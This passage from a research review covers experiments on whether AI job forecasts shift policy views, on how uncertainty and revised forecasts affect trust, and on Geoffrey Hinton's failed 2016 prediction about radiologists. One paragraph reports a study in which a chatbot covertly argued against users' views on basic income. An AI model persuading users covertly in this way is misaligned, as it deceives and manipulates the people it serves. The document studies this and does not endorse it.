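| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant effect |

The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene from 64% in the control group to about 71%. An experiment as small as Menon and Zhang's would detect an effect of that size about two times in three, and the effect of the balanced statement less than one time in three. Some of the disagreement between the two studies may therefore be due to the difference in their number of participants.

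Participants could select any number of nine policies, and support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly after every statement, even the optimistic one. Being told that AI will create jobs gives people little reason to want higher unemployment benefits, so reading about the subject at all may have led them to select more policies. Battiston and colleagues conclude that the narratives did not translate into more demand for redistribution. This is hard to reconcile with their regression results, but it is fair if it refers only to the effect of the messages' content.

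The paper's title refers to the petitions. The researchers argue that politicians have little reason to campaign on AI, because talking about it makes people less willing to act. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign, but the pessimistic one, which is closest to a warning about jobs, had no significant effect. Willingness is also a weak measure of action, since almost 43% of participants said they intended to sign a petition and about 3% did.

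About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey, and the differences between the groups had gone. With about 750 people in each group, the second survey would probably have detected the pessimistic statement's effect if all of it had lasted, but had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it if half had lasted. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government had also given people other things to think about. Most of the effect probably faded.

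### Telling workers the odds for their own occupation

The strongest evidence that fear of automation changes policy preferences comes from Golin and Rauh's *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2023). In March and April 2022, they surveyed 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 who had a job or were looking for one. On average, respondents gave a 35% probability of losing their job, or not finding one, within the next ten years because of automation, robots or AI.

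Half of the participants then saw a figure for their own occupation beside their own guess, in red if the figure was higher. Some read that it came from expert economists at the University of Oxford, and others that it came from people like them in similar jobs. Both groups actually saw the average answer from workers in that occupation in a 2020 survey, not an expert forecast. Golin and Rauh do not claim that the figures were accurate, since they needed them only to shift people's beliefs.

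Seeing a figure raised support for redistribution by 0.06 standard deviations, just short of significance at the 5% level. How the figure compared with people's own guesses mattered much more. Among people whose occupational figure was at least 50 percentage points above their guess, support rose by 0.34 standard deviations. They also wanted an average income tax rate 4 points higher and were 9.3 points more inclined to join a union. A figure up to 50 points above the guess raised support for redistribution by 0.12 standard deviations, and a figure below the guess had no systematic effect.

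In the most striking result, very bad news raised the preferred basic income by 77 log points, roughly a doubling. However, the measure exaggerates the response of people who start from zero. The result would be about the same if one person in nine switched from wanting no basic income to wanting $1,000 a month and nobody else changed their mind.

Some of the surprises were also implausibly large. In the largest, someone who had put their own risk at 0% saw a figure of 100%. An occupation can average 100% only if every worker who answered for it in 2020 was certain of losing their job, which is likely only where very few answered. The results for very bad news show what a drastic change of belief might do, but ordinary forecasts seldom surprise people that much.

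Golin and Rauh found a split that a simple comparison of averages would hide. About 55% of the people who saw a figure received bad news and nearly all the rest received good news, so the average surprise was only 2.4 points. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) encountered a similar problem in the United States and Germany in *The End of Work Feels Near*. Scientific information about the likely effects of automation reduced people's concern about jobs overall, but it raised or lowered their demand for policy depending on what they had believed before. Opposite reactions could also explain Menon and Zhang's null results, because a date of 2030 is bad news for some readers and good news for others, and their changes of opinion can cancel out.

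The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes experiments in the United States and Britain in which people who read that AI replaces jobs expressed significantly less trust in democratic institutions. The researchers argue that communicators can counteract this by explaining that the course of AI is not fixed. Golin and Rauh found that bad news did not reduce trust in politicians, though good news raised it slightly. The job experiments largely did not test trust in the forecaster. The closest test was Golin and Rauh's comparison of sources, in which the Oxford economists had no clear advantage over "people like you".

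### Why the experiments disagree

The most obvious difference is that Golin and Rauh told workers the risk to their own occupation, while Menon and Zhang described a threat to professions in general. People can accept that AI will take many jobs without thinking it will take theirs, as American polls also show. Golin and Rauh cite a 2022 experiment by Ladreit in which information about the whole economy changed people's beliefs about the overall risk, but not about their own occupations, and did not change their policy preferences. Battiston and colleagues likewise found that none of their statements significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job.

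This cannot be the whole explanation. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) describes three earlier experiments by Zhang in which raising awareness of workplace automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers. According to Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, Zhang gave some people general information and others information about their own job, and both kinds changed factual beliefs about automation but not policy preferences. The experiment by Battiston and colleagues raised demand for intervention without changing people's sense of personal risk.

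The samples and measures also differ. Golin and Rauh excluded everyone outside the workforce, but a survey of all US adults includes retired people, who have no job to lose. If 30% of a sample cannot feel personally threatened, an effect of 0.20 standard deviations among the rest falls to 0.14 across the whole sample. Golin and Rauh also combined six questions about taxes and benefits into one index, which reduces some of the noise in individual answers. Battiston and colleagues found their clearest effect on the broad question of whether politicians should intervene at all, which people can answer yes to without choosing a policy or considering its cost.

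The results also depend on which policy people are asked about. Haslberger and colleagues describe an experiment in which information about technological risk increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. However, Menon and Zhang also asked about limits on automation, and the dates they gave participants made no difference to the answers.

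These results suggest that naming a nearby year may not make a threat feel concrete, though construal level theory implies that it should. A legal clerk can learn which tasks would go from a video of a machine drafting the clerk's usual documents, but not from the date "2026". If that is right, forecasters who want people to understand what is coming should spend more effort describing the milestone than stressing how close it is. This remains a guess, though, because none of these experiments directly compared a date with a demonstration.

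Haslberger and colleagues' own experiment raises doubts about whether people must feel afraid to support a policy. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 British adults of working age, all with ChatGPT accounts, three realistic office tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to. The people who used it did not think their own jobs were at greater risk, and they became more positive about AI and less keen on government limits. Yet they also expressed more support for progressive social policy, a change that measuring only personal worry would have missed. The researchers think that using the tool made people consider what it might do to others.

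### One text in 2024 and repeated forecasts in 2026

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang measured how one short text affected Americans' views minutes after they read it. Since then, the public has heard many more forecasts, from people with much larger audiences, and the share expecting AI to reduce jobs has risen in several polls. The experiment doesn't rule out that these forecasts contributed to the rise. A half-point shift in opinion from one message is too small to detect in a group of 610, but the effects of 20 such messages could add up if they last. Battiston and colleagues' follow-up gives reason to doubt that they do.

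*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides better evidence on repetition. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' opinions on universal basic income whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their views had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved views by 21 points, though the researchers measured that change immediately afterwards. Opinions on basic income can evidently change, so it is harder to attribute Menon and Zhang's null result to stubborn respondents. A short text that gives a date may just be a weak argument for a basic income.

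Public forecasts could be more powerful than a chatbot's covert asides because people know who is speaking, hear the same claim from several sources, discuss it with colleagues and can compare it with events. In March 2024, a reader had little reason to believe that AI would threaten nurses and software engineers by 2026. That reader may since have watched AI take over part of a colleague's work, and would probably now find a forecast for 2028 more believable than the earlier one. Another reader may have noticed that nurses still have their jobs and become more sceptical of all such dates. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that a single survey cannot track how people's views change over time. Researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly as the forecast dates pass.

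Survey experiments are also badly suited to measuring whether timelines make people think about AI in the first place, which they might well do. Menon and Zhang asked the control group when machines would take their jobs and how worried they were, so by the policy questions these participants were already thinking about AI and unemployment, like those who had read the forecasts. If forecasts work mainly by making AI a higher priority for people, an experiment that raises the subject with everyone will hide most of the effect.

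## Experiments on whether admitting uncertainty or revising a forecast costs trust

A forecaster who publishes an 18% chance of an event in 2027 admits to not knowing what will happen, will probably see the year pass without the event, and will then have to publish new numbers. Any of this could make listeners trust the forecaster less. The experiments on AI and jobs hardly measured trust, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how people judge AI forecasters who admit uncertainty, get a forecast wrong or revise one. Psychologists have run such tests with official statistics and weather forecasts, and the loss of trust they found was often smaller than forecasters fear.

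### Ranges and vague hedges

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier research and found limited and mixed evidence that admitting uncertainty makes scientists and journalists look incompetent, as they often assume it does. In research by Johnson and Slovic, for example, a numerical range made an agency seem honest and competent to some people and dishonest and incompetent to others.

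Van der Bles and colleagues then ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, one group read only that the United Kingdom had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table pools the four experiments and shows how much each addition changed people's ratings, in standard deviations.

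| Rating | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

The range slightly reduced people's trust in the number and had no detectable effect on their trust in the people behind it. The verbal statement reduced trust in the number more than three times as much. This is probably because readers told only "somewhat higher or lower" have to guess the size of the error, and they guess a large one. In the fourth experiment, the loss of trust was closely related to how uncertain people thought the number was.

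The comparison is imperfect because the verbal statement contained the word "uncertainty" and the range did not. The format of the range also mattered in the third experiment, where participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not significantly reduce trust in the figure, but adding "±99,000", which means the same thing, reduced it by more than a third of a standard deviation. In the fourth experiment, the ± format did not significantly reduce trust. Adding only the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but readers did not notice any uncertainty either.

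The fourth experiment used migration figures to test whether a divisive subject would change the result. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

On 15 October 2019, the researchers repeated the test on the live BBC News website. Each reader of an article on the labour market saw one of three versions, chosen at random, which said unemployment had risen to "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 who answered a short survey, those who saw the range thought the figure less certain, but they did not trust the figure, the statisticians or the journalist any less. With about 510 readers per version, the test had roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting a drop in trust of 0.15 standard deviations, so it could have missed a drop of that size. Readers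 rated the statisticians' competence and trustworthiness separately, and the two ratings were closely related (a correlation of 0.80). The ratings gave no sign that the range made the statisticians look more honest but less able.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues studied this question in the context of the COVID-19 pandemic in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (2021), with 10,519 people in several countries. In a later version with almost the same title, they report that responses varied between countries and warn that very wide ranges may reduce trust. Van der Bles and colleagues had earlier halved and doubled their unemployment range without finding a consistent effect.

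AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers, concludes in a *Paper Summary* of the 2020 experiments that expressing uncertainty to the public in numbers "is fine". That is a fair reading for unemployment, which statisticians have already measured. But nobody can yet measure the subject of a forecast, and people generally dislike uncertainty when making decisions about the future.

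Experiments with weather forecasts suggest that probabilities can nevertheless increase trust. *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 398 students were asked to advise schools on whether to close for snow. Half saw only a predicted depth, such as 4 inches, and the others also saw the chance of 6 inches or more, the depth at which schools should close. The students made 130 decisions and learned the outcome after each one. Those who saw probabilities trusted the forecasts more, by 0.17 points on a six-point scale (about 0.12 standard deviations), and made slightly better decisions.

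The probabilities in that experiment were reliable. *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (2020) describes an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, Burgeno and Joslyn, in which adding probabilities to the forecasts did not increase trust. They suspect this was because the probabilities were unreliable. Six inches of snow fell half the time, whether the forecast had given a 30% or a 60% chance, and the students in the experiment could discover this only by comparing many forecasts with many outcomes.

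### Experts who contradict each other

People who follow AI news hear from many forecasters who often disagree. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it a chance of 30% or less. Listeners might respond differently to such a disagreement than to one expert's range, which admits the limits of what anyone knows. When two experts contradict each other, a listener may conclude that one of them is incompetent.

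In *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, Su, Burgeno and Joslyn (2021) showed 349 students snow forecasts from two services side by side. Students' average trust in a forecast was 3.51 out of 6 when it turned out to be right and 2.40 when it was wrong. Whether the other service had agreed made no significant difference to trust overall, but disagreement led students to expect a wider range of outcomes and make more cautious decisions.

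Disagreement may still make people less willing to rely on any of the experts. Su and colleagues cite experiments in which people were less confident in their financial decisions when their advisers disagreed, and a survey after Hurricane Katrina in which conflicting evacuation orders contributed to some residents' reluctance to leave. None of these researchers compared disagreement with a range from a single source, so it remains unclear which reduces trust more. The two snow services' forecasts also differed by only an inch or two, while AI experts can disagree about whether an event will happen at all.

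### Warnings that come to nothing

The false-alarm effect occurs when people trust or respond to warnings less after earlier warnings did not come true. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) measured it in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, in which students decided whether to salt a town's roads on 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 from a virtual budget, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most of the students received advice from a computer program, and the researchers varied how high the chance of freezing had to be for the program to recommend salting.

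| Chance of freezing at which the program advised salting | Warnings | False alarms | Freezing nights without a warning | Average trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 |

Trust was 0.43 points lower at the 10% setting than at the 40% setting, just under half a standard deviation. Most of that gap lies between the first two rows. Among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on trust, decision quality or how closely they followed the advice. At 40%, the program failed to warn of 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and students followed its advice less closely than at the middle settings.

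A good warning system can produce mostly false alarms. In the 20% row, the program gave the best possible advice for the costs involved, and 64% of its warnings were false alarms. Similarly, if a forecaster rightly urges people to prepare for an 18% chance of a very damaging event, the event probably won't happen.

Half of the students who received advice also saw the probability of freezing, and they trusted the forecasts more than the other half did, by a quarter of a point or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Seeing the probability raised trust by 0.09 points at the 10% setting, where false alarms were most common, and by 0.41 points at the 20% setting. With about 40 students in each group, these figures are too imprecise to show where probabilities raised trust most, or whether they reduced the effect of false alarms on trust.

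An earlier road-salting experiment, in which Joslyn and LeClerc doubled the forecasts' average error, provides better evidence that probabilities limit the damage from errors. On nights when salting was the right choice, students who saw only a temperature salted less often once the forecasts became less accurate (58% of the time, down from 63%). Students who also saw probabilities salted more often (72%, up from 64%), and they lost less trust. In the 2023 snow experiment, probabilities reduced the loss of trust, but most of it remained. A 5-inch error multiplied the odds of a lower trust rating by about 2.2 when students saw only a depth, and by about 1.8 when they also saw a probability. Su and colleagues note that Joslyn and LeClerc's students remained less trusting even after the forecasts improved.

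Tornado warnings provide evidence from outside the laboratory. About 74% of US tornado warnings over a recent five-year period were false alarms, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015). *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by Simmons and Sutter, used records going back to 1986 to compare regions with different false-alarm rates. Trainor and colleagues report that Simmons and Sutter's research linked high rates to a 29–40% increase in the likelihood of deaths and injuries. False alarms may not be the cause, because regions with many of them may also differ in other ways that a statistical analysis does not fully capture.

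Trainor and colleagues questioned households within a month of severe weather. A county's actual false-alarm rate predicted whether people took protective action, but it didn't predict how common they thought false alarms were. That is hard to explain if people consciously count failed warnings and stop responding. In a later survey in the southeastern United States, the actual rate predicted neither. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked perceived errors to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to a weaker response to hypothetical future warnings. Most older research on hurricanes and floods found no false-alarm effect. Repeated false alarms probably reduce people's response to tornado warnings, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

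### Forecasts that change

On a Wednesday in October 2016, forecasters in western Washington State warned of historic winds that Saturday. By late Friday the danger was receding, but they did not immediately lower the public forecast. The extreme winds never came, and critics across the country accused the forecasters of gross exaggeration. Burgeno and Joslyn used the case in their 2020 paper to show what can happen when forecasters keep their forecasts consistent to protect public trust.

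Three experiments then tested whether consistency was worthwhile. In each, students saw Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts of Wednesday's snow, advised whether to close schools, learned how much snow had fallen, and rated their trust from 1 to 6.

| Experiment | Students analysed | Trust lost when the forecast changed | Trust lost when it was wrong | Trust if changed and right | Trust if unchanged and wrong |
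|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 3.25 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 162 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 3.29 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 158 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

Burgeno and Joslyn found that changing the forecast reduced trust by standardised effects of 0.24, 0.34 and 0.61, while being wrong reduced it by 0.79, 0.69 and 0.79. Changing the forecast reduced trust most in the third experiment, where forecasters sometimes replaced a correct forecast with a wrong one. The last two columns show the choice forecasters face when new information arrives. Students trusted the forecaster who changed and was right more than the one who held firm and was wrong, although the difference in the third experiment was not significant. They also understood that the newer forecast was the better guide, and gave it several times as much weight as the older one in their own estimates.

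In the 2023 experiment, which used real forecasts from a snowstorm in February 2017, changes to the forecast even increased trust. Each inch of error raised the odds of a lower trust rating by 15%, while each inch of difference between Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts reduced those odds by 7–8%. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that the changes alerted students to the uncertainty and made them more careful.

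Revisions can also mislead people by looking like a trend. In an early experiment by the Norwegian psychologists Hohle and Teigen, 62 students read that a climate scientist now gave a 70% chance of about 3°C of warming by 2100, and guessed what she would say in ten years. Students who read that her earlier figure was 60% expected her to say about 75%, while those who read that it was 80% expected about 62%. But the best guess about a good forecaster's next probability is the current one, because if the scientist had reason to think she would say 75% later, she should already have said so.

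This also holds for an AI timeline, although it may not look that way. In the invented forecast from the start of 2027, the chance that the milestone would arrive by the end of 2030 was 53%. A year later, if nothing else has been learned, that chance will be 100% if the event has happened and 42.7% if it has not. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, equals the original figure:

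0.18 × 100% + 0.82 × 42.7% ≈ 53%

The forecaster should therefore expect no change on average, but will usually lower the probability a little and occasionally raise it to 100%. Until the event happens, the public sees only the small reductions, unless other evidence outweighs them. Readers who treat these reductions as a trend may wrongly conclude that the event will keep receding, and anyone could make the same mistake with the AI Futures Project's changing dates.

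Hohle and Teigen (2018) tested the limits of this effect in *When probabilities change*. It persisted when people considered reasons for the revision, and even when two different experts had made the forecasts at different times. So someone who hears one laboratory head say "five years" and another later say "three" may see a trend when the two only disagree. The effect disappeared when people also saw an earlier forecast that broke the pattern, as when the forecasts went from 70% to 60% and back to 70%. Forecasters could therefore help readers by publishing every past forecast alongside the new one.

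Lowering a probability is also risky if the event then happens. Hohle and Teigen's participants judged a forecast lowered from 50% to 40% as less accurate than a single forecast of 40%. An AI forecaster who moves a predicted date later shortly before the milestone arrives could face the same reaction.

### Where the comparison with AI timelines breaks down

The students in the snow experiments saw between 24 and 130 forecasts and learned within moments whether each was right. Their trust depended mostly on accuracy. An AI timeline concerns one event that may be years away, so listeners have too few settled forecasts to learn whether a particular forecaster's 18% is reliable. The finding that probabilities increase trust may therefore not apply to AI timelines. Revising a forecast may also reduce trust more for AI, because a weather forecaster who revises can be proved right the next day,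 while an AI forecaster may wait a decade. Forecasters could provide some of the missing track record by publishing enough forecasts of nearer or more specific milestones in advance.

False alarms are also harder to identify for AI forecasts than for tornado warnings. The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force, but Trainor and colleagues found that people defined a false alarm in widely different ways. People who disagree about what AGI is will disagree even more about whether a forecast of it has failed. Someone who remembers only that 2027 was "the most likely year" may wrongly count the forecast as a false alarm if AGI doesn't arrive that year. Unlike a tornado warning, a warning about AI may also prompt governments or companies to prevent the event it predicts.

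The weather experiments measured what Burgeno and Joslyn call calculative trust, which is based on a forecaster's performance. They did not measure relational trust, which is based on the forecaster's intentions and goals. Students had no reason to suspect the motives of an invented weather service, but many Americans think AI companies want to replace workers. If a chief executive with a product to sell gives a range, people might think the executive is being more honest or is preparing an excuse.

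The finding most likely to apply to AI is that ranges and vague hedges affect trust differently. Participants in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments read a number once, from a source whose accuracy they could not check, which is how most people encounter an AI timeline. The main doubt is whether the finding holds for wider ranges. An estimate that unemployment fell by between 17,000 and 215,000 is very imprecise, but every value in the range is a fall. A forecast that runs from next year to "never" leaves open whether the event will happen at all, and readers may not give its author the same credit for candour.

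## Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists

On 27 October 2016, Geoffrey Hinton made a forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, at a machine learning conference held in Toronto by the Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-ups. Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. His forecast is one of the few well-known AI timelines whose dates have passed.

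### What Hinton said

Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, according to the transcription in *Is the Singularity Near?*. He called it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would outperform radiologists because it would get much more experience. He added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already." Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected.

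Later accounts often leave out Hinton's allowance that it might take ten years. Boys Who Cried AI's *Geoffrey Hinton*, an entry in an online archive of failed predictions, quotes only the five-year claim and gives 2021 as the predicted date. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, also mentions only five years. Fortune (2026) included the longer period but wrote "10 at most", which turned a loose second guess into a firm limit. With the ten years included, the forecast period ran until October 2026.

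Hinton told an interviewer in June 2026 that his forecast about radiologists was "just a lecture at a hospital" and not a public statement, according to the transcript of Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He may have been thinking of an earlier talk, because he told the 2016 conference that he had said the same thing at a hospital and that it "didn't go down too well".

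Hinton predicted that software would read scans better than radiologists. He also implied that hospitals would not need the radiologists they were training, since his advice makes little sense otherwise. British radiologists train for five years, according to Medibuddy's *Complete Guide to Clinical Radiology ST3 Application and Recruitment (2026)*, so a doctor who started in 2017 would have qualified in 2022. That training would have been wasted if software had made radiologists unnecessary by 2021, and would have led to about four years of work if this had happened by 2026.

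### Whether software outperformed radiologists

The five-year date passed without software overtaking radiologists in general. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, published in December 2022, reports a test of an AI system on one part of the exam that British radiologists must pass to practise independently. Candidates have 35 minutes to interpret 30 X-ray images and must get at least 27 right. With the images it could not interpret left out, the software was right 79.5% of the time and passed two of ten mock exams. Radiologists who had recently passed the real exam averaged 84.8% and passed four.

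According to *Artificial Intelligence: Is It Armageddon for Breast Radiologists?*, algorithms had matched or beaten people at some narrow tasks, especially in breast imaging. But most radiology models answer one question about one type of image, such as whether a chest scan shows lung nodules, as the writer Deena Mousa explains in an article that Gans quotes. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work.

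US regulators had approved more than 1,000 AI applications for medicine by May 2025, with radiology a prime target, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models in radiology, The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports. These figures do not show whether AI reads scans better than radiologists, because a tool can win approval and save a great deal of time without doing so. One Mayo radiologist helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star, but she still interprets scans.

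The ten-year date is harder to judge because Hinton never defined the milestone. "Better than radiologists" could mean better than the average radiologist on common X-rays, or better than the best specialists on every kind of scan. The exam result is also four years old, and AI has improved greatly since. Hinton himself said in June 2026, four months before the ten years ended, that he had been "way early", though he still expected AI to read nearly all scans eventually. His forecast about AI's ability was therefore wrong at five years, and at ten it was right at most for some kinds of image.

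### Why hospitals still needed radiologists

The employment claim failed much more clearly. The Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, had 400 radiologists by 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,478 radiology positions in March 2026. The Royal College of Radiologists' 2024 census found that Britain had about 29% fewer consultants than it needed and projected a 39% shortfall by 2029, according to Medibuddy.

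Pay also rose. According to Mousa's article, American radiologists earned $520,000 on average in 2025, over 48% more than in 2015, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over the same period, so the real increase in pay was closer to 9%. If AI had been making radiologists redundant, their pay should have fallen.

Hinton's mistake was partly about what radiologists do. He told Big Technology that his idea of a radiologist came from a former student who did not particularly like people and had taken a job that involved only interpreting scans. Mousa reports that diagnosis takes up only about a third of radiologists' time. They spend the rest on work such as supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors and teaching.

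Demand matters as much as the mix of tasks. The number of radiologists a hospital needs depends on how many scans it does and how much of a radiologist's time each one takes. Suppose radiologists spend a third of their time reading scans, and their other work grows in line with the number of scans. If software halves reading time, each scan takes a sixth less of their time, and the hospital needs as many radiologists as before once it does 20% more scans. If software does all the reading, the hospital has to do 50% more scans to need the same number of radiologists. The first reason Hinton now gives for why his forecast was bad is that doctors order more scans when reading gets cheaper.

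The same arithmetic shows how much a shortage can absorb. A 29% shortfall means that Britain has 71 consultants for every 100 it needs. If software did all the reading and the number of scans stayed the same, the need would fall from 100 to about 67. Complete success for the ability forecast would then have roughly ended the shortage, with few radiologists left over. (This applies Mousa's estimate of a third to Britain, where the share may differ.)

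Law and insurance also slow the replacement of radiologists. The European Society of Radiology's white paper *What the radiologist should know about artificial intelligence* identifies responsibility for the diagnosis as the main legal issue. Mousa adds that American developers need new approval when they retrain a model, and that insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty program could harm many patients.

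The gap between the two claims was visible at the time. After the conference, Gans and his co-authors studied radiologists' work for their book *Prediction Machines* and identified five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take and overriding the software. They left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill those roles. Gans thinks Hinton was competent to predict what software could do but not to advise on training radiologists, which depended on matters outside his field.

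### Whether AI put students off radiology

If students believed Hinton, some may have given up a good career for nothing, and hospitals may have lost doctors they needed. Several surveys suggest that AI did discourage students from choosing radiology. *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty* (Gong, Nugent and colleagues, 2019) reports a March 2018 survey of 322 students. Their main worry was lower demand for radiologists, which 67.7% expected AI to cause, while only 29.3% expected AI to replace radiologists. Anxiety about AI led one-sixth of the students who would otherwise have ranked radiology first to rule it out.

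In Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology*, 49% of 484 students agreed that AI made them less likely to consider radiology, while 27% disagreed. A student who always wanted to be a surgeon could truthfully agree, so the 49% doesn't measure how many potential radiologists the specialty lost. In Thailand, about 28% gave the same answer, according to *Attitudes and perceptions of Thai medical students regarding artificial intelligence in radiology*. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* reports that in São Paulo, 11 of the 26 students who had considered radiology dropped the idea because of AI.

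An American survey of 463 students gives a better idea of the scale because it compared their rankings with and without AI. Health Imaging's *Artificial intelligence deters one-sixth of medical students from pursuing radiology* reports that 21.4% would have ranked radiology first if AI were not a factor, and 17.7% did so once they took it into account. The net loss was again about a sixth of the potential first choices, but only about 17 students.

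Students interested in radiology were overrepresented in these samples. In the Canadian survey, 70 of the 322 respondents (22%) ranked it as their first choice. Among all Canadian graduates applying for specialist training between 2021 and 2025, the share never exceeded 4.3%, according to the national matching service, CaRMS (2025). Students interested in the subject were probably more likely to respond, so the results are a poor guide to medical students as a whole.

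Actual applications to radiology did not collapse. In Canada, five of 85 radiology residency positions were still open after the first round in 2019, but the second round filled them (CaRMS, 2019). In 2023 the first round filled all 83 (CaRMS, 2023). In 2026 there were 92 positions (CaRMS, 2026), or 0.89 for each Canadian graduate who put radiology first, which implies about 103 such applicants.

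In the United States, interest in radiology had been falling for a decade before a 2017 survey, *Resident Physicians' Perceptions of Diagnostic Radiology and the Declining Interest*, but it then recovered. Futela, Malhotra and colleagues found in *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates* that competition for places rose sharply between 2016 and 2018, just after Hinton's forecast. The worst year since then was 2020, when 35 of 1,146 diagnostic positions went unfilled, according to the *Matching Plan Committee Notification* from the programme directors' association (APDR). No diagnostic positions went unfilled in 2023.

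American applications have since fallen again. APDR counted 15.5% fewer applicants in the 2026 cycle than in 2023, while applicants to all specialties fell by only about 2%. Francis Deng, a radiologist who studies the matching process, guessed in Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025) that students were discouraged by the low success rates of earlier applicants and by uncertainty about AI after recent advances in models that handle both text and images. If AI is responsible, those advances are a more likely cause than Hinton's 2016 forecast.

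British applications to radiology rose steeply, but so did applications to other specialties. The table's 2018 figures come from NHS England, and its 2025 figures come from *‘Grim’ career prospects*.

| Specialty | Applications, 2018 | Posts, 2018 | Applications, 2025 | Posts, 2025 | Increase in applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical radiology | 1,090 | 291 | 4,011 | 356 | 3.7 times |
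| Anaesthetics | 1,428 | 581 | 6,779 | 539 | 4.7 times |
| Emergency medicine | 700 | 369 | 5,081 | 357 | 7.3 times |

Radiology may have lost some ground to the other two specialties, and AI could be one reason. The number of applications also overstates the number of doctors applying, since each can now make up to five, according to NHS England's *Impact of Medical Training Prioritisation Act on specialty training recruitment* (2026). But with 11 applications per post, Britain is short of radiologists because it trains too few, rather than because of a lack of applicants. American programmes filled 98% of their diagnostic radiology positions in 2026, based on figures in AuntMinnie (2026).

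The forecast is therefore very unlikely to have caused the shortage of radiologists, but it may still have harmed individuals. A trainee doctor writing in The New Republic knows people who chose other careers because of such predictions, and some of them might have been better radiologists than those who took their places. No one knows how many blame Hinton in particular. Sit and colleagues suspect that prominent computer scientists and the media shaped students' views, but they did not test this, and their survey measured the influence of AI in general.

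Students' fears also persisted when Hinton's five-year forecast came due in 2021. Murphy reports in *Concerns about the future of AI are deterring students from pursuing radiology* that when one American class took the same survey in 2017 and 2021, the share expecting technology to limit job prospects in radiology rose from 50% to 71%. More recently, RT Medical reports that only 2.5% of 401 Canadian students and trainee doctors called AI "extremely influential" in their choice of specialty, while 57% reported a slight or moderate influence.

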